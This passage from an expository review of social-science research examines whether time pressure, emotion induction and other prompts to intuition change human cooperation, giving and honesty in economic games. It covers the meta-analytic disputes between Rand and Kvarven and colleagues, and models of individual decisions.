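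The cause of the gap is less clear. Neither the hurried group nor the delayed group differed significantly from the people given no time instructions, and slightly more than half of the gap lies between those people and the delayed group. Yet Isler and Yilmaz found that making people wait did not help them solve puzzles. Perhaps people who have just trained on a game and are then told to wait before answering suspect a catch and look for the choice that pays best. That would count as deliberation, but of a kind the experimenter had suggested.

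Isler, Maule and Starmer returned to the public goods game, giving 935 people in Britain 40 pence each. They let participants practise with the slider beforehand and warned them that they would earn nothing from the game if they broke the time limit. These measures kept compliance high, at 90.0% among the hurried participants and 92.7% among the delayed ones. The experiment also compared three sets of instructions: the short original text, a long mathematical explanation of the sort economists use, and a version with an on-screen calculator for trying out different contributions.

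| Instructions | Share who understood the game | Extra giving under time pressure, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 43.3% | 7.44 (−0.22 to 15.10) |
| With calculator | 51.4% | 4.75 (−2.81 to 12.32) |
| Long | 31.8% | −0.49 (−7.93 to 6.95) |

With the short instructions, the effect was significant on a rank-based test (p = 0.025), and excluding the few participants who answered late hardly changed it. Isler and colleagues presented this as the first independent confirmation that time pressure raises cooperation. By their count, researchers outside Rand's group had run 12 earlier experiments on time limits in social dilemmas, and none had found this effect. Isler and colleagues had expected no effect with the long instructions because, they argued, mathematics makes everybody deliberate.

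The evidence is weaker than that presentation suggests. The results for the short and long instructions differ by about 8 points, with a margin of error of nearly 11, so the experiment doesn't establish that the instructions mattered. Averaged over all three sets of instructions, hurried people gave about 4 points more, but the margin of error just includes zero. With the short instructions, time pressure had a significant effect only on people who understood the game. This fits the hypothesis well, because only they could have noticed, on reflection, that giving cost them money. But the 21 laboratories had far more participants who understood the game, and found no such effect among them.

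The same three researchers, with Simon Gächter, an economist who studies cooperation, soon ran two preregistered experiments with 3,653 people that let them check their own result. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of the public goods game. In the ordinary version, each player has ten tokens and decides how many to put into the common pot. In the maintenance version, the group's 40 tokens start in the pot and each player decides how many to take out, up to ten. The payoffs are identical, because leaving a token in the pot has the same effect as contributing one.

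The first study used the usual ten-second limits. Isler and colleagues recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one found in 2018. They again withheld earnings from anyone who broke the limit, and 93.6% of the hurried participants and 88.9% of the delayed ones complied. The hurried group took about 6 seconds on average and the delayed group 28.

Hurried people contributed 6.31 tokens and delayed people 6.43. The difference of 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, was in the opposite direction to the 2018 result and was much the same in both versions of the game. The study closely repeated the earlier experiment, with the same recruiting website, the same penalty for lateness and similarly brief instructions, but did not find the earlier effect. It is also the clearest answer to Rand's objection, because almost everybody followed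 the instructions.

Defenders of the effect can object that ten seconds is too long. Isler and colleagues asked participants how deliberately they had decided, on a scale from 1 (very intuitively) to 4 (very deliberately). Hurried people averaged 2.23, people with no time instructions 2.29 and delayed people 2.32, so the hurried group reported deciding almost as deliberately as the others. People aren't always good judges of how they decided, but the objection was reasonable, and Isler and colleagues cut the limit to five seconds in their second study.

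### Shorter limits

The old problem partly returned, because only 58.9% of the hurried participants answered within five seconds, whereas 91.9% of the others waited the full ten. But Isler and colleagues included everyone in their analysis, and half of the latecomers had answered by 6.4 seconds. This time the hurried participants also felt hurried, and were much more likely than the others to say that they had lacked time to think.

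The stronger time pressure made people slightly less cooperative. Hurried participants contributed 6.20 tokens and delayed ones 6.50 (p = 0.043). The difference came entirely from the maintenance game, where time pressure lowered contributions by about 6 points; it had no effect in the ordinary game. Isler and colleagues see this as support for the self-control account, because people may find it harder to resist taking from a full pot than to resist keeping what they already have.

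The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The overall effect and the difference between the two games (p = 0.046) barely reached significance, and the first study had found neither. The overall effect of time was no longer significant when Isler and colleagues controlled separately for whether people knew what was best for themselves and what was best for the group.

In the ordinary game, only 0.8% of hurried players contributed nothing (about 3 people), compared with 4.8% of delayed players (about 19). On this measure, extra time did make some people selfish, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. But these are small numbers of people, Isler and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison, and in their first study the difference was slightly reversed (3.1% of hurried players and 2.0% of delayed ones).

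*Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) had already reported that extreme time pressure lowers cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. That experiment also has a selection problem. Its analysis left out people who failed questions about the rules, and the hurried group ended up with 127 fewer people than the delayed group. According to the paper, the missing people would have had to give 60% of their money on average to overturn the result, while average cooperation in the study was well below 50%.

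This is reassuring only if people who fail such questions are about as generous as everyone else. In the 2021 experiments, people who were wrong about which choice would earn them the most gave slightly more than those who answered correctly, while people who were wrong about which choice would earn the group the most gave much less. Without knowing which mistake the missing people made, it is hard to say which way their absence biased the result.

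Apart from Everett and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, none of these experiments found that a few seconds of thought raised or lowered giving by much. The amount people gave after waiting is at least as informative as the effect of the wait. In the 2021 experiments, delayed participants took nearly half a minute and still contributed 67% of their tokens in the ordinary game and 63% in the maintenance game. Misunderstanding explains little of this generosity, since even participants who correctly said that contributing nothing would earn them the most contributed 61% on average.

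## The pooled evidence on cooperation and giving

Most experiments are too small to detect an effect of a few cents, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise experiments. Most of these meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments and estimates its average. Combining experiments can't remove a bias they share, though. The average also depends on which experiments the researcher includes, and much of the disagreement about intuition and cooperation comes from that choice.

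### Cooperation

Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants in total, in which experimenters manipulated how people think when they play economic games. People showed 17.3% more pure cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition than when they promoted deliberation. Strategic cooperation did not differ significantly. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern.

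The 17.3% is a relative increase, which makes it sound larger than it is. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) compares Rand's results with its own in percentage points, and the comparison implies that his main estimate was about 6.1 points. That is roughly the difference between giving 35% of one's money and just over 41%, or about 25 cents out of $4. His main estimate left out people who hadn't followed the instructions. With everyone included, the effect was about 4.2 points, or 17 cents out of $4.

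The 67 studies and 17,647 participants cover both pure and strategic cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues, who looked only at pure cooperation, count 51 experiments on it in Rand's data, which leaves 16 on strategic cooperation. With so few experiments, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that thinking has no effect on strategic cooperation.

Rand found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. But the estimate fell as new experiments were added. Kvarven and colleagues combined 44 experiments from Rand's data with more recent ones, including those from the 21 laboratories of the joint replication, for a total of 82 experiments and 29,315 participants. They analyzed all participants, including those who had not followed the instructions. On average, promoting intuition raised cooperation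 by 2.19 percentage points (p = 0.005), about half of Rand's estimate for all participants.

The average of 2.19 points is a poor guide to what any particular experiment will find, because the effect varies widely. The results of single experiments ranged from 9 points against the hypothesis to 32 points in its favour, a wider spread than chance alone would produce. Kvarven and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 27.08, a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −8 and +12 points.

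Kvarven and colleagues compared the experimenters' methods to find the source of the variation. The table gives the estimates that their regression implies, with the equivalent in a game where each player has $4.

| How experimenters promoted intuition | Effect on cooperation, in points | Out of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people to rely on emotion instead of reason | 15.5 | 62 cents |
| Other instructions, or a foreign language | 3.2 | 13 cents |
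| Writing about a time when intuition worked | 1.8 | 7 cents |
| Cognitive load | 1.3 | 5 cents |
| Time pressure | 0.6 | 2 cents |
| Depletion | 0.4 | 2 cents |

Only the instruction to rely on emotion, known as emotion induction, had an effect significantly different from that of time pressure. Six of the 82 experiments used it. Without them, the average effect falls to 1 point (p = 0.076), and the standard deviation of the true effects falls from 5.2 points to 2.1.

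By a rough calculation, those six experiments account for around half of the overall effect. They make up about 7% of the data and have an average effect of 15.5 points, so they contribute about 1.1 points. The other 93%, with an average effect of 1 point, contributes about 0.9. Kvarven and colleagues also looked separately at preregistered studies. The average effect in these was 0.79 points and not statistically significant, even though they include the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Everett and colleagues, which found a large effect.

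### The dispute over emotion induction

*Affect and prosocial behavior* (Gärtner, Andersson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of emotion induction. The experiment randomly assigned 1,828 Swedish adults to three groups. One group read that many people consider the heart the body part most connected with good decisions, and was therefore advised to rely on their hearts rather than their brains. A second group read the same text with "heart" and "brain" swapped. The third got no such advice. Everyone then made six kinds of choices about real money, in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, both roles of a trust game, and dictator games with a stranger and with a charity.

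The heart group behaved more generously than the brain group, by 0.32 standard deviations on a combined measure. The difference was significant in every kind of choice except the public goods game, the most common game in this literature.

Kvarven and colleagues suspect a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants. Telling people to use their hearts sounds like asking them to be nice, while telling them to use their brains sounds like warning them not to be foolish. Participants given ten seconds to decide may guess that the study is about speed, but they can't easily tell whether the researcher expects fast decisions to be kind or selfish. According to Capraro, Rand himself raised the problem of demand effects in 2016.

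Still, there is a case for counting the experiments that told people to rely on emotion. In *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, Rand (2019) included every experiment he found that manipulated reliance on intuition in a real decision about pure cooperation, and this instruction manipulates it quite directly. It also seems to reduce thinking, since it lowered the number of correct answers to Isler and Yilmaz's puzzles more than time pressure or cognitive load did. If thinking undermines cooperation, the method that best prevents thinking should raise cooperation the most. Gärtner and colleagues found a similar sign of reduced thinking when they asked people to choose between a bowl of ten jellybeans and a bowl of a hundred. The larger bowl held more winning beans but gave worse odds. In the heart group, 63% chose the better odds, compared with 70% in the brain group.

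But on the puzzles, the instruction to use emotion had only about 1.4 times as large an effect as a ten-second limit, while its effect on cooperation is 25 times as large as that of time pressure. Something other than a lack of thinking must therefore account for most of the effect on cooperation.

In the study by Gärtner and colleagues, the heart group was 0.11 standard deviations more generous than the group that got no advice, and the brain group was 0.21 less generous. About two-thirds of the gap between the two groups therefore came from people who had been told to use their brains. Yet these people showed little sign of thinking harder than usual. They did no better on the jellybean question than the people without advice (70% against 67%, a difference that could be due to chance), and Isler and Yilmaz likewise found that telling people to use reason didn't help them solve puzzles.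 Perhaps the brain group gave less because the instructions had asked them to set their sympathy aside. Doing that, whether sincerely or to please the experimenter, is different from thinking longer about what to do. Gärtner and colleagues acknowledge that "emotion" may have suggested empathy to their participants as well as intuition.

Rand's 2019 update covered 91 experiments and found an overall effect of 3.1 points. Without emotion induction, the effect was 1.6 points and still statistically significant (p = 0.009). Replying to an early version of Kvarven and colleagues' paper, Rand argued that they had found no effect because they left out decisions in games where players move in turn, such as the second player's decision in a trust game. He also blamed poor experimental designs, in which many participants don't understand the game or ignore the instructions.

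Kvarven and colleagues tested most of this. They added the missing games in various combinations, always excluding emotion induction, and no estimate was above 1.8 points or statistically significant. Effects were not detectably larger in experiments where more people followed the instructions. The 21 laboratories had found no effect among people who understood the payoffs.

The analyses also differ in whether they include experiments that mention the time limit in the instructions, before the decision screen. Rand's 2016 analysis excluded them because the warning might make people rush through the rules. Kvarven and colleagues included them, partly because most of the data came from Tinghög and colleagues, whose participants had largely kept to the limit.

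When emotion induction is excluded, the two sides' estimates are close. The p-values imply 95% intervals of about −0.1 to 2.1 points for Kvarven and colleagues and 0.4 to 2.8 points for Rand. The first interval just includes zero and the second just excludes it, which is why Kvarven and colleagues report no compelling evidence for intuitive cooperation and Rand reports support for it. Their estimates amount to 4 and 6 cents out of $4, respectively, or one and two extra cooperators per hundred players in a prisoner's dilemma.

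The lower figure is more credible because it is close to the result from preregistered studies, which are less exposed to publication bias. It is also too small for ordinary experiments to detect reliably. Kvarven and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need at least 50,176 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. A typical experiment with a few hundred people could get a statistically significant result only if it greatly overestimated the effect.

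### Giving to someone who can't respond

The dictator game is a simpler test of altruism, but the social heuristics hypothesis makes a less clear prediction for it. In *Social Heuristics and Social Roles*, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016) point out that handing someone money and later getting it back leaves nobody better off, so even in repeated dealings a habit of giving wouldn't by itself benefit the giver. It might do so indirectly, if people who seem selfish lose friends or jobs. They argue that this applies more to women, because others expect women to be unselfish and penalise them in hiring, pay and promotion when they aren't. Women should therefore be more likely than men to acquire a habit of giving.

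To test this, Rand and colleagues combined 22 experiments with 4,366 participants. Thirteen were their own unpublished experiments, including failed pilots, which they used to avoid selecting only successes. They also kept participants who had broken the time limits. Promoting intuition raised women's giving by 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.7), or 15 cents out of $4. It lowered men's giving by 2.0 points, though this effect was not quite statistically significant. The effects on women and men differed by 5.5 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

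Rand and colleagues then looked more closely at three of these experiments, in which 1,831 people had also rated their own personalities. Deliberation reduced giving most among women who described themselves in traditionally masculine terms, such as dominant and independent. The researchers had predicted this because they thought such women have learned the same generous habits as other women but don't endorse them when they think. But since the data came from the same experiments, this result doesn't independently confirm that the sexes differ.

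A year later, in *Social dilemma cooperation* (2017), Rand contrasted these results with those for cooperation. In 31 studies with 13,447 participants, promoting intuition raised cooperation by similar amounts in men and women. He took the contrast as support for the hypothesis, because in daily life everyone benefits from cooperating, while mainly women benefit from giving.

The largest meta-analysis of giving, published in 2020, did not support the gender finding. It had separate results for men and women from 50 experiments with 10,728 participants. Promoting intuition had almost no effect on women (−0.008 standard deviations) and made men slightly less generous (−0.079), but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

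This reversal occurred because the effect on women appeared only in the experiments that had first suggested it. The new analysis excluded four of the original 22 experiments because they had deceived participants. In the remaining 18, women still gave 0.135 standard deviations more when relying on intuition. In the 32 experiments that Rand and colleagues did not have, women relying on intuition gave 0.070 standard deviations less and men 0.066 less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Without the effect on women, the contrast between giving and cooperation is also much weaker.

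The 2020 analysis pooled men and women from 60 experiments, with 12,574 people in 12 countries. About two-thirds of the experiments were dictator games with another participant, and in the rest people could donate to a charity. The average effect of promoting intuition was −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.070 to 0.041. In Rand and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of giving was about a quarter of the money available. On that basis, promoting intuition lowers giving by 1 to 2 cents out of $4, with an interval from 7 cents less to 4 cents more. None of the four methods of reducing thought had a significant effect by itself.

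If the effect for men is real, a little thought makes them more generous by about 9 cents out of $4, contrary to the idea that deliberation makes people selfish. But the effect was not significant in the newer experiments alone, so it deserves much the same caution as the earlier finding about women.

Even if the average effect is near zero, reflection could make people kinder in some experiments and more selfish in others. Thirteen of the 60 experiments had significant results, with intuition reducing giving in eight and increasing it in five. If the true effect were always zero, chance would produce about three significant results. The excess could come from real differences between experiments, or from researchers and journals favouring significant results.

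The 2020 analysis tested for such differences and mostly found none. The effect didn't depend detectably on the amount of money, the country, the kind of participant or whether the recipient was a charity. The possible exception was the wording of the game. In eight experiments where the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it, intuition seemed to favour leaving it. This result was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. It also conflicts with Isler and colleagues' finding that hurried participants took slightly more from a common pot than those who had to wait.

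The same publication reported a new experiment designed to work even if intuition is generous in some people and selfish in others. In either case, people whose intuition and deliberation disagree should have to use self-control and have less of it left afterwards. At the University of Nottingham, 198 students each made 16 dictator decisions. Half faced real sacrifices, such as choosing between £8 for each player and £12 for themselves with nothing for the recipient. For the other half, the option that was best for them was also best for the recipient, such as £12 for themselves and £8 for the recipient rather than £8 for themselves and nothing for the recipient. All the students then spent five minutes on the ink-colour task that depletion studies use.

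Students who had faced sacrifices found their decisions much harder and more uncomfortable, but they did almost as well on the colour task, with 146 correct answers compared with 149 in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against a conflict between intuition and deliberation, because the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also relied on the disputed depletion effect. If that effect does not exist, the two groups would have performed equally well however much conflict they had felt.

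Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik (2025) examined the variation more directly in a larger study, *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality*. A representative sample of 1,390 Norwegians played a dictator game, some of them under time pressure. The researchers also randomly varied participants' experience with economic games, but found no evidence that it changed the effect of time pressure. They then treated different parts of the sample as separate studies and pooled the results. The effects hardly varied, and about 5% were statistically significant, as one would expect by chance if time pressure affected nobody's giving. They conclude that the apparent links between intuition and generosity in earlier work are probably false positives.

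### Honesty, trust and reciprocity

The 2024 version of Capraro's review covers more kinds of behaviour than the other meta-analyses. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (Margoni, Nava and colleagues, 2026), which Capraro co-wrote, summarises the results of this and related meta-analyses. Two of the results concern the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything.

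| Decision | Effect of promoting intuition |
|---|---|
| Giving in a dictator game | No reliable effect |
| Sending money in a trust game | No reliable effect |
| Returning money in a trust game | No reliable effect |
| Making an offer in an ultimatum game | Higher offers |
| Responding to a low offer in an ultimatum game | More rejections |
| Lying at the expense of an abstract victim, such as the experimenter | More lying |
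| Lying at the expense of a particular person | No increase in lying |

Margoni and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which intuition increased cooperation, but the doubts about emotion induction also apply to that effect.

In the trust game, people who rely on intuition don't reliably return more money to strangers. This is a problem for the view that people have a general habit of pure cooperation, because such a habit should lead them to return more.

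Ultimatum offers complicate Rand's finding about strategic cooperation. These offers are strategic because generous ones are more likely to be accepted. Rand's category combines them with the money people send in trust games, so a real effect on one could disappear in the average. The higher offers don't show that intuition is altruistic, because a proposer who decides quickly may offer more to avoid rejection, while one who takes time to think may work out that a smaller offer will probably be accepted.

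Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money, as giving does, but it harms the proposer instead of helping him. Suppose a man offers a woman $1 out of $10. If she rejects it at once, she loses $1 and he loses $9. If she thinks it over and accepts, both are better off, although he gets to keep the gains from an unfair offer.

The results on honesty are also mixed. When the victim of a lie is abstract, people who rely on intuition lie more, so reflection seems to restrain a selfish impulse. But Margoni and colleagues also report that intuition promotes honesty when it takes mental effort to work out which choice pays best. People who would have to calculate to find a profitable lie may tell the truth because it is easier.

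Capraro's theory that intuition serves self-preservation fits much of this pattern, including the higher offers, since proposers have reason to fear rejection. But he developed the theory to organise these same results, so they are not an independent test of it.

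## Why extra thought moves people in different directions

If a little thought makes eight people in a hundred more generous and another eight more selfish, average giving can stay the same. The meta-analyses compare averages, so they can't distinguish this from thought changing nobody's mind. Other studies measure how long people take over each decision, what they look at first and how often they change their answer.

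### Fast choices and intuitive choices

Rand, Greene and Nowak's first evidence that people are intuitively generous was that those who decided faster gave more. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object that people also decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them. A man who cares little about strangers will quickly refuse to give up $10 so that one of them gets $3, but he may hesitate if giving up $1 would get the stranger $30. An experimenter will therefore find that selfish choices are faster when generosity is expensive and generous choices are faster when it is cheap.

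Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play a four-person public goods game at three rates of return. The middle rate is the usual one.

| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of players | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave more only when giving was cheap, and the difference at the middle rate could be due to chance. If speed revealed a cooperative intuition, they should have given more at every rate. In a dictator game with 25 people, selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the gap disappeared when Krajbich and colleagues compared choices in which people's preferences were equally strong.

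Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) found in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* that people who gave an intermediate amount took longer to decide than people who gave very little or nearly everything. They attributed the delay to conflict between wanting the money and wanting to cooperate. When they encouraged people to rely on intuition, cooperation rose but people felt no less torn, so a slow decision may involve more conflict without more deliberation.

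Whether people who decide faster are more generous depends partly on who takes part, which explains why studies of response times have disagreed. In *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues combined eight studies with 5,232 participants. Faster participants cooperated more if their social value orientation was prosocial, but less if they were individualists.

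Quick answers can also be mistakes. In an ordinary public goods game, the most profitable contribution is zero, so every mistake looks like generosity, and someone who picks an amount at random gives half her money on average. In *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) designed games in which the most profitable contribution was somewhere between nothing and everything. Some contributions then left both the giver and the rest of the group worse off. Neither a selfish nor a generous person would want that, so Recalde and colleagues counted those contributions as mistakes.

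Fast deciders made more of these mistakes. They contributed more than slow deciders when the most profitable amount was below the midpoint and less when it was above, because they gave about the same in both games while slow deciders adjusted to the payoffs. The pattern held when the experimenters imposed time limits, so random assignment doesn't remove the problem. These games were harder to understand than the usual one, but fast deciders also gave less in a simpler game where contributing everything was best for everybody.

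This seems to conflict with Rand and Kraft-Todd's result for profitable giving, but they excluded people who misunderstood the payoffs, which probably removed many of the mistakes. Some of the small average effect of time pressure on cooperation may come from hurried people choosing more randomly.

### A model of one decision

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first developed for memory and perception, describes how a person gets from seeing two options to choosing one:

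1. She starts somewhere between two thresholds, one for each option.
2. She takes in considerations one after another, such as what she would lose and what the other person would gain. Each moves her towards one threshold.
3. The process is noisy, so some steps go the wrong way. The average movement, called the drift, reflects how strongly she prefers one option.
4. She chooses when she reaches a threshold.

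Time pressure moves the thresholds closer together, so that she decides on less evidence.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give some money away. Each consideration moves her one step towards giving with probability 0.52 and one step towards keeping the money with probability 0.48. When she isn't in a hurry, each threshold is four steps from the midpoint, and when she is, two. Writing r for 0.48/0.52, her chance of giving is

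(1 − rᵈ) / (1 − rⁿ),

where d is the number of steps from her starting point to the threshold for keeping the money and n is the number of steps between the thresholds. If she starts one step towards giving and has plenty of time, d is 5 and n is 8, and she gives 70% of the time.

| Where she starts | Chance of giving, unhurried | Chance of giving, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 58% | 54% |
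| One step towards giving | 70% | 78% |
| One step towards keeping | 45% | 28% |

If she starts midway between giving and keeping, hurrying makes her choice closer to random. If she starts nearer to one option, hurrying makes her more likely to choose it, because she has less time to move away from it. Extra thought therefore makes her less generous if she starts near giving and more generous if she starts near keeping, even though she weighs the same considerations in the same way in both cases.

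The example also shows why speed is a poor sign of intuition. Starting from the midpoint without hurrying, she needs about 16 steps on average. If her preference were strong enough that 80% of steps went towards giving, she would need only about seven. The thresholds would be just as far apart, so she would be faster because the choice was easier, not because she was less careful.

However, time pressure can make people with a head start less extreme if their preference is strong enough. If 60% of steps went towards giving, the woman who starts one step in that direction would give 90% of the time unhurried and 88% hurried, because thinking longer would mostly help her act on her preference.

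### Leanings under time pressure

Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, tested this explanation with 102 people, who each made 200 dictator decisions. In one, the dictator chose between 95 for herself and 18 for the other player, or 85 for herself and 21 for the other. Chen and Krajbich assumed that people value an option at

own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff),

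where β measures how much they dislike being ahead. In this example the generous option costs the dictator 10 and narrows the gap from 77 to 64, so she prefers it if her β is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

Participants had two seconds for some decisions, had to wait ten seconds for others, and could take as long as they liked for the rest. Time pressure made people who were generous in the untimed decisions more generous, and people who were selfish in them more selfish. Having to wait made selfish people less selfish. It seemed to make generous people less generous too, but that change could be due to chance.

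Chen and Krajbich then fitted the model to the untimed decisions alone. On a scale where 0 is the threshold for the generous option and 1 the threshold for the selfish one, people who had become more generous under time pressure started at 0.40 and people who had become more selfish started at 0.55. The starting points estimated from untimed decisions therefore helped to predict how people responded to time pressure. Because the two groups were similar in size, with 46 people leaning towards generosity and 56 towards selfishness, strong but opposite individual responses could nearly cancel out in an average. Women were no more likely than men to lean towards generosity.

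But the head start may be a product of the experiment. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who keep making the same choice shift their starting point to save time, which makes sense for someone with 200 similar decisions to make. A person who plays one game once has had no chance to do this, so any leaning she has must come from elsewhere.

In repeated games, experience can change the drift as well. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (Gallotti and Grujić, 2019) fitted the model to two repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one, people played 100 rounds with the same partner. In the other, each person made one choice per round that applied to all eight of their neighbours. In both experiments about 60% cooperated at first, with a starting point slightly on the side of cooperation and almost no drift. The pairs then drifted towards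 cooperation, which was almost universal after about 70 rounds. In the game with eight neighbours, the drift went towards defection, and cooperation fell to about 20%.

Gallotti and Grujić treat the starting point of a decision as intuition and the drift from it as deliberation. On that reading, people started with the same leaning, and deliberation moved them in opposite directions depending on how others had treated them. But the study measured strategic cooperation, so it is weak evidence about altruism.

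### What people look at first

Hurried people may also choose differently because they haven't read everything. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 60 people as they decided whether to accept a proposed division of money with another person or take $50 each. They had 1.5 seconds to decide in some rounds and ten seconds in others. With the short limit, people tended to look at their own payoff during the first three-tenths of a second. This tendency was weaker in people whose choices suggested they cared more about the other person's payoff.

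Time pressure lowered the share of generous choices from 41% to 37%, but this average effect did not recur in two further samples. In all three samples, participants who were very selfish or very generous when hurried became less so with more time. Some of this could happen by chance, because a person who happens to choose generously in a few hurried rounds will probably look less generous in the others, but Teoh and colleagues report that chance doesn't account for the result.

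Unlike Chen and Krajbich, they found that generosity in the slower rounds did not predict how a person would respond to hurrying. A model that included where people looked predicted these responses in held-back data better than one with only a starting bias (correlations of 0.48 and 0.22). Both studies found that having more time made people less extreme, but they differ on whether hurrying exaggerates a leaning already visible in unhurried choices.

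A second experiment showed that attention affects choices and doesn't merely reflect them. Two hundred people had to click to uncover the two payoffs, and in some rounds Teoh and colleagues chose which one they uncovered first. Under time pressure, people chose less generously when they had to see their own payoff first than when they had to see the other person's first. This didn't happen when they had enough time to look at both.

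Which payoff people check first also depends on the game. Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), in *The Games We Play*, compared dictators with proposers in an ultimatum game. Time pressure made dictators more likely to check their own payoff first. It made proposers, whose offers could be rejected, more likely to check their partner's first, at least in the larger of the two experiments. In both games, hurried people who looked first at the other person's payoff chose more generously.

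Hurrying made dictators less generous in both experiments. When partners could reject the choice, hurrying had no effect in one experiment and reduced generosity less in the other. The evidence that the games differ is weaker in the larger experiment, where hurried people made 16% of their choices without looking at either payoff. The difference between the games in that experiment is statistically significant only if the analysis excludes those guesses, which Teoh and Hutcherson hadn't planned to do.

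Attention can mislead researchers on other subjects too. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment in which time pressure made people less drawn to immediate rewards, although the usual theory of impulsive intuition predicts the opposite. The experimenters attributed this to hurried people looking more at the size of the payments and less at their timing. Likewise, a dictator's choice under a two-second limit may reflect which number she read first rather than what she would have wanted after reading both.

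### How often people change their minds

The two-response experiments by Bago and colleagues show more directly what happens when people think again. Across seven studies, about 750 people made a first choice under a time limit of two to six seconds, and then an unhurried second one. In four of the studies, they had to wait at least ten seconds before choosing again. The table combines the studies of each game. "Prosocial" means choosing the more equal split as a dictator, contributing in the public goods game, or rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game.

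| Game | Same choice both times | Changed from selfish to prosocial | Changed from prosocial to selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 84.4% | 9.6% | 6.1% |
| Ultimatum | 85.5% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Public goods | 78.5% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| All | 83.1% | 8.8% | 8.1% |

About one choice in six changed after extra thought, and the changes almost cancelled out. Of the choices that ended up selfish, 15% had started out prosocial, and of those that ended up prosocial, 19% had started out selfish. Bago and colleagues conclude that people mostly differ in their intuitions, and that neither generosity nor selfishness usually requires overcoming a first impulse. This seriously challenges general claims that deliberation makes people more selfish or more prosocial.

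The direction of the effect depended on the game. Second thoughts made players slightly more generous in all three dictator game studies and made them contribute less in both public goods studies. The ultimatum game studies had opposite results.

The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this fall in contributions, as Bago and colleagues acknowledge. There is some evidence against another possible explanation, that people were correcting hasty mistakes. In rounds where contributing was best for everyone, about 86% of first choices were to contribute, and the second choices were no better, so lack of time wasn't what confused the remaining players.

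These figures don't measure the effect of deliberation exactly. The wish to look consistent may hide some changes, and chance probably produces others. Someone who is nearly indifferent may answer differently the second time without having thought any harder, and people did report more difficulty with the first choices that they later changed. A comparison group that answered twice under the same time pressure would show how many changes happen without extra thought.

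All these games also tell people everything they need to know in one or two lines. A dictator who has read "61 for you, 39 for the other player" learns nothing more from another ten seconds with it. Bago and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases and accept that deliberation may have a larger effect when people have something new to consider, such as the other player's reputation.

### Finding a reason not to give

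People can also use extra thought to justify what they already want to do. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) examined this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a dictator game. Dictators chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or $5 for each. When they knew both people's payoffs, 74% chose $5 each.

In another version, dictators knew they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what the recipient would get. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and the dictator could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Almost half didn't click. When the payoffs were the same as in the original game, only 38% of dictators chose the fair option.

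Not knowing the recipient's payoffs gives the dictator an excuse. Until she clicks to reveal them, each option gives the recipient $1 or $5 with equal probability, or $3 on average, so taking the $6 seems to harm nobody. If she cared only about how much the recipient got, she would want to find out whether giving up $1 would get him another $4. Dana and colleagues infer that many people who share do so to avoid feeling or looking selfish. They call whatever allows someone to be selfish without that discomfort "moral wiggle room."

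The original comparison involved fewer than 20 dictators in each group, but the finding has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this kind, covering 6,531 participants, and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when the experimenter provided it.

Some of those people may have stayed ignorant through inattention, because ignorance was the default. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance. Inattention could explain this difference, but so could excuse-making, since it is harder to feel innocent after asking not to know.

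In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) studied a different excuse, the risk that a donation will achieve nothing. She first estimated the donation each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. She then replaced some of the certain payments with lotteries. When participants compared payments to the same recipient, they treated risk to the charity's money much like risk to their own. When they chose between money for the charity and money for themselves, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payment and less averse to risk in their own.

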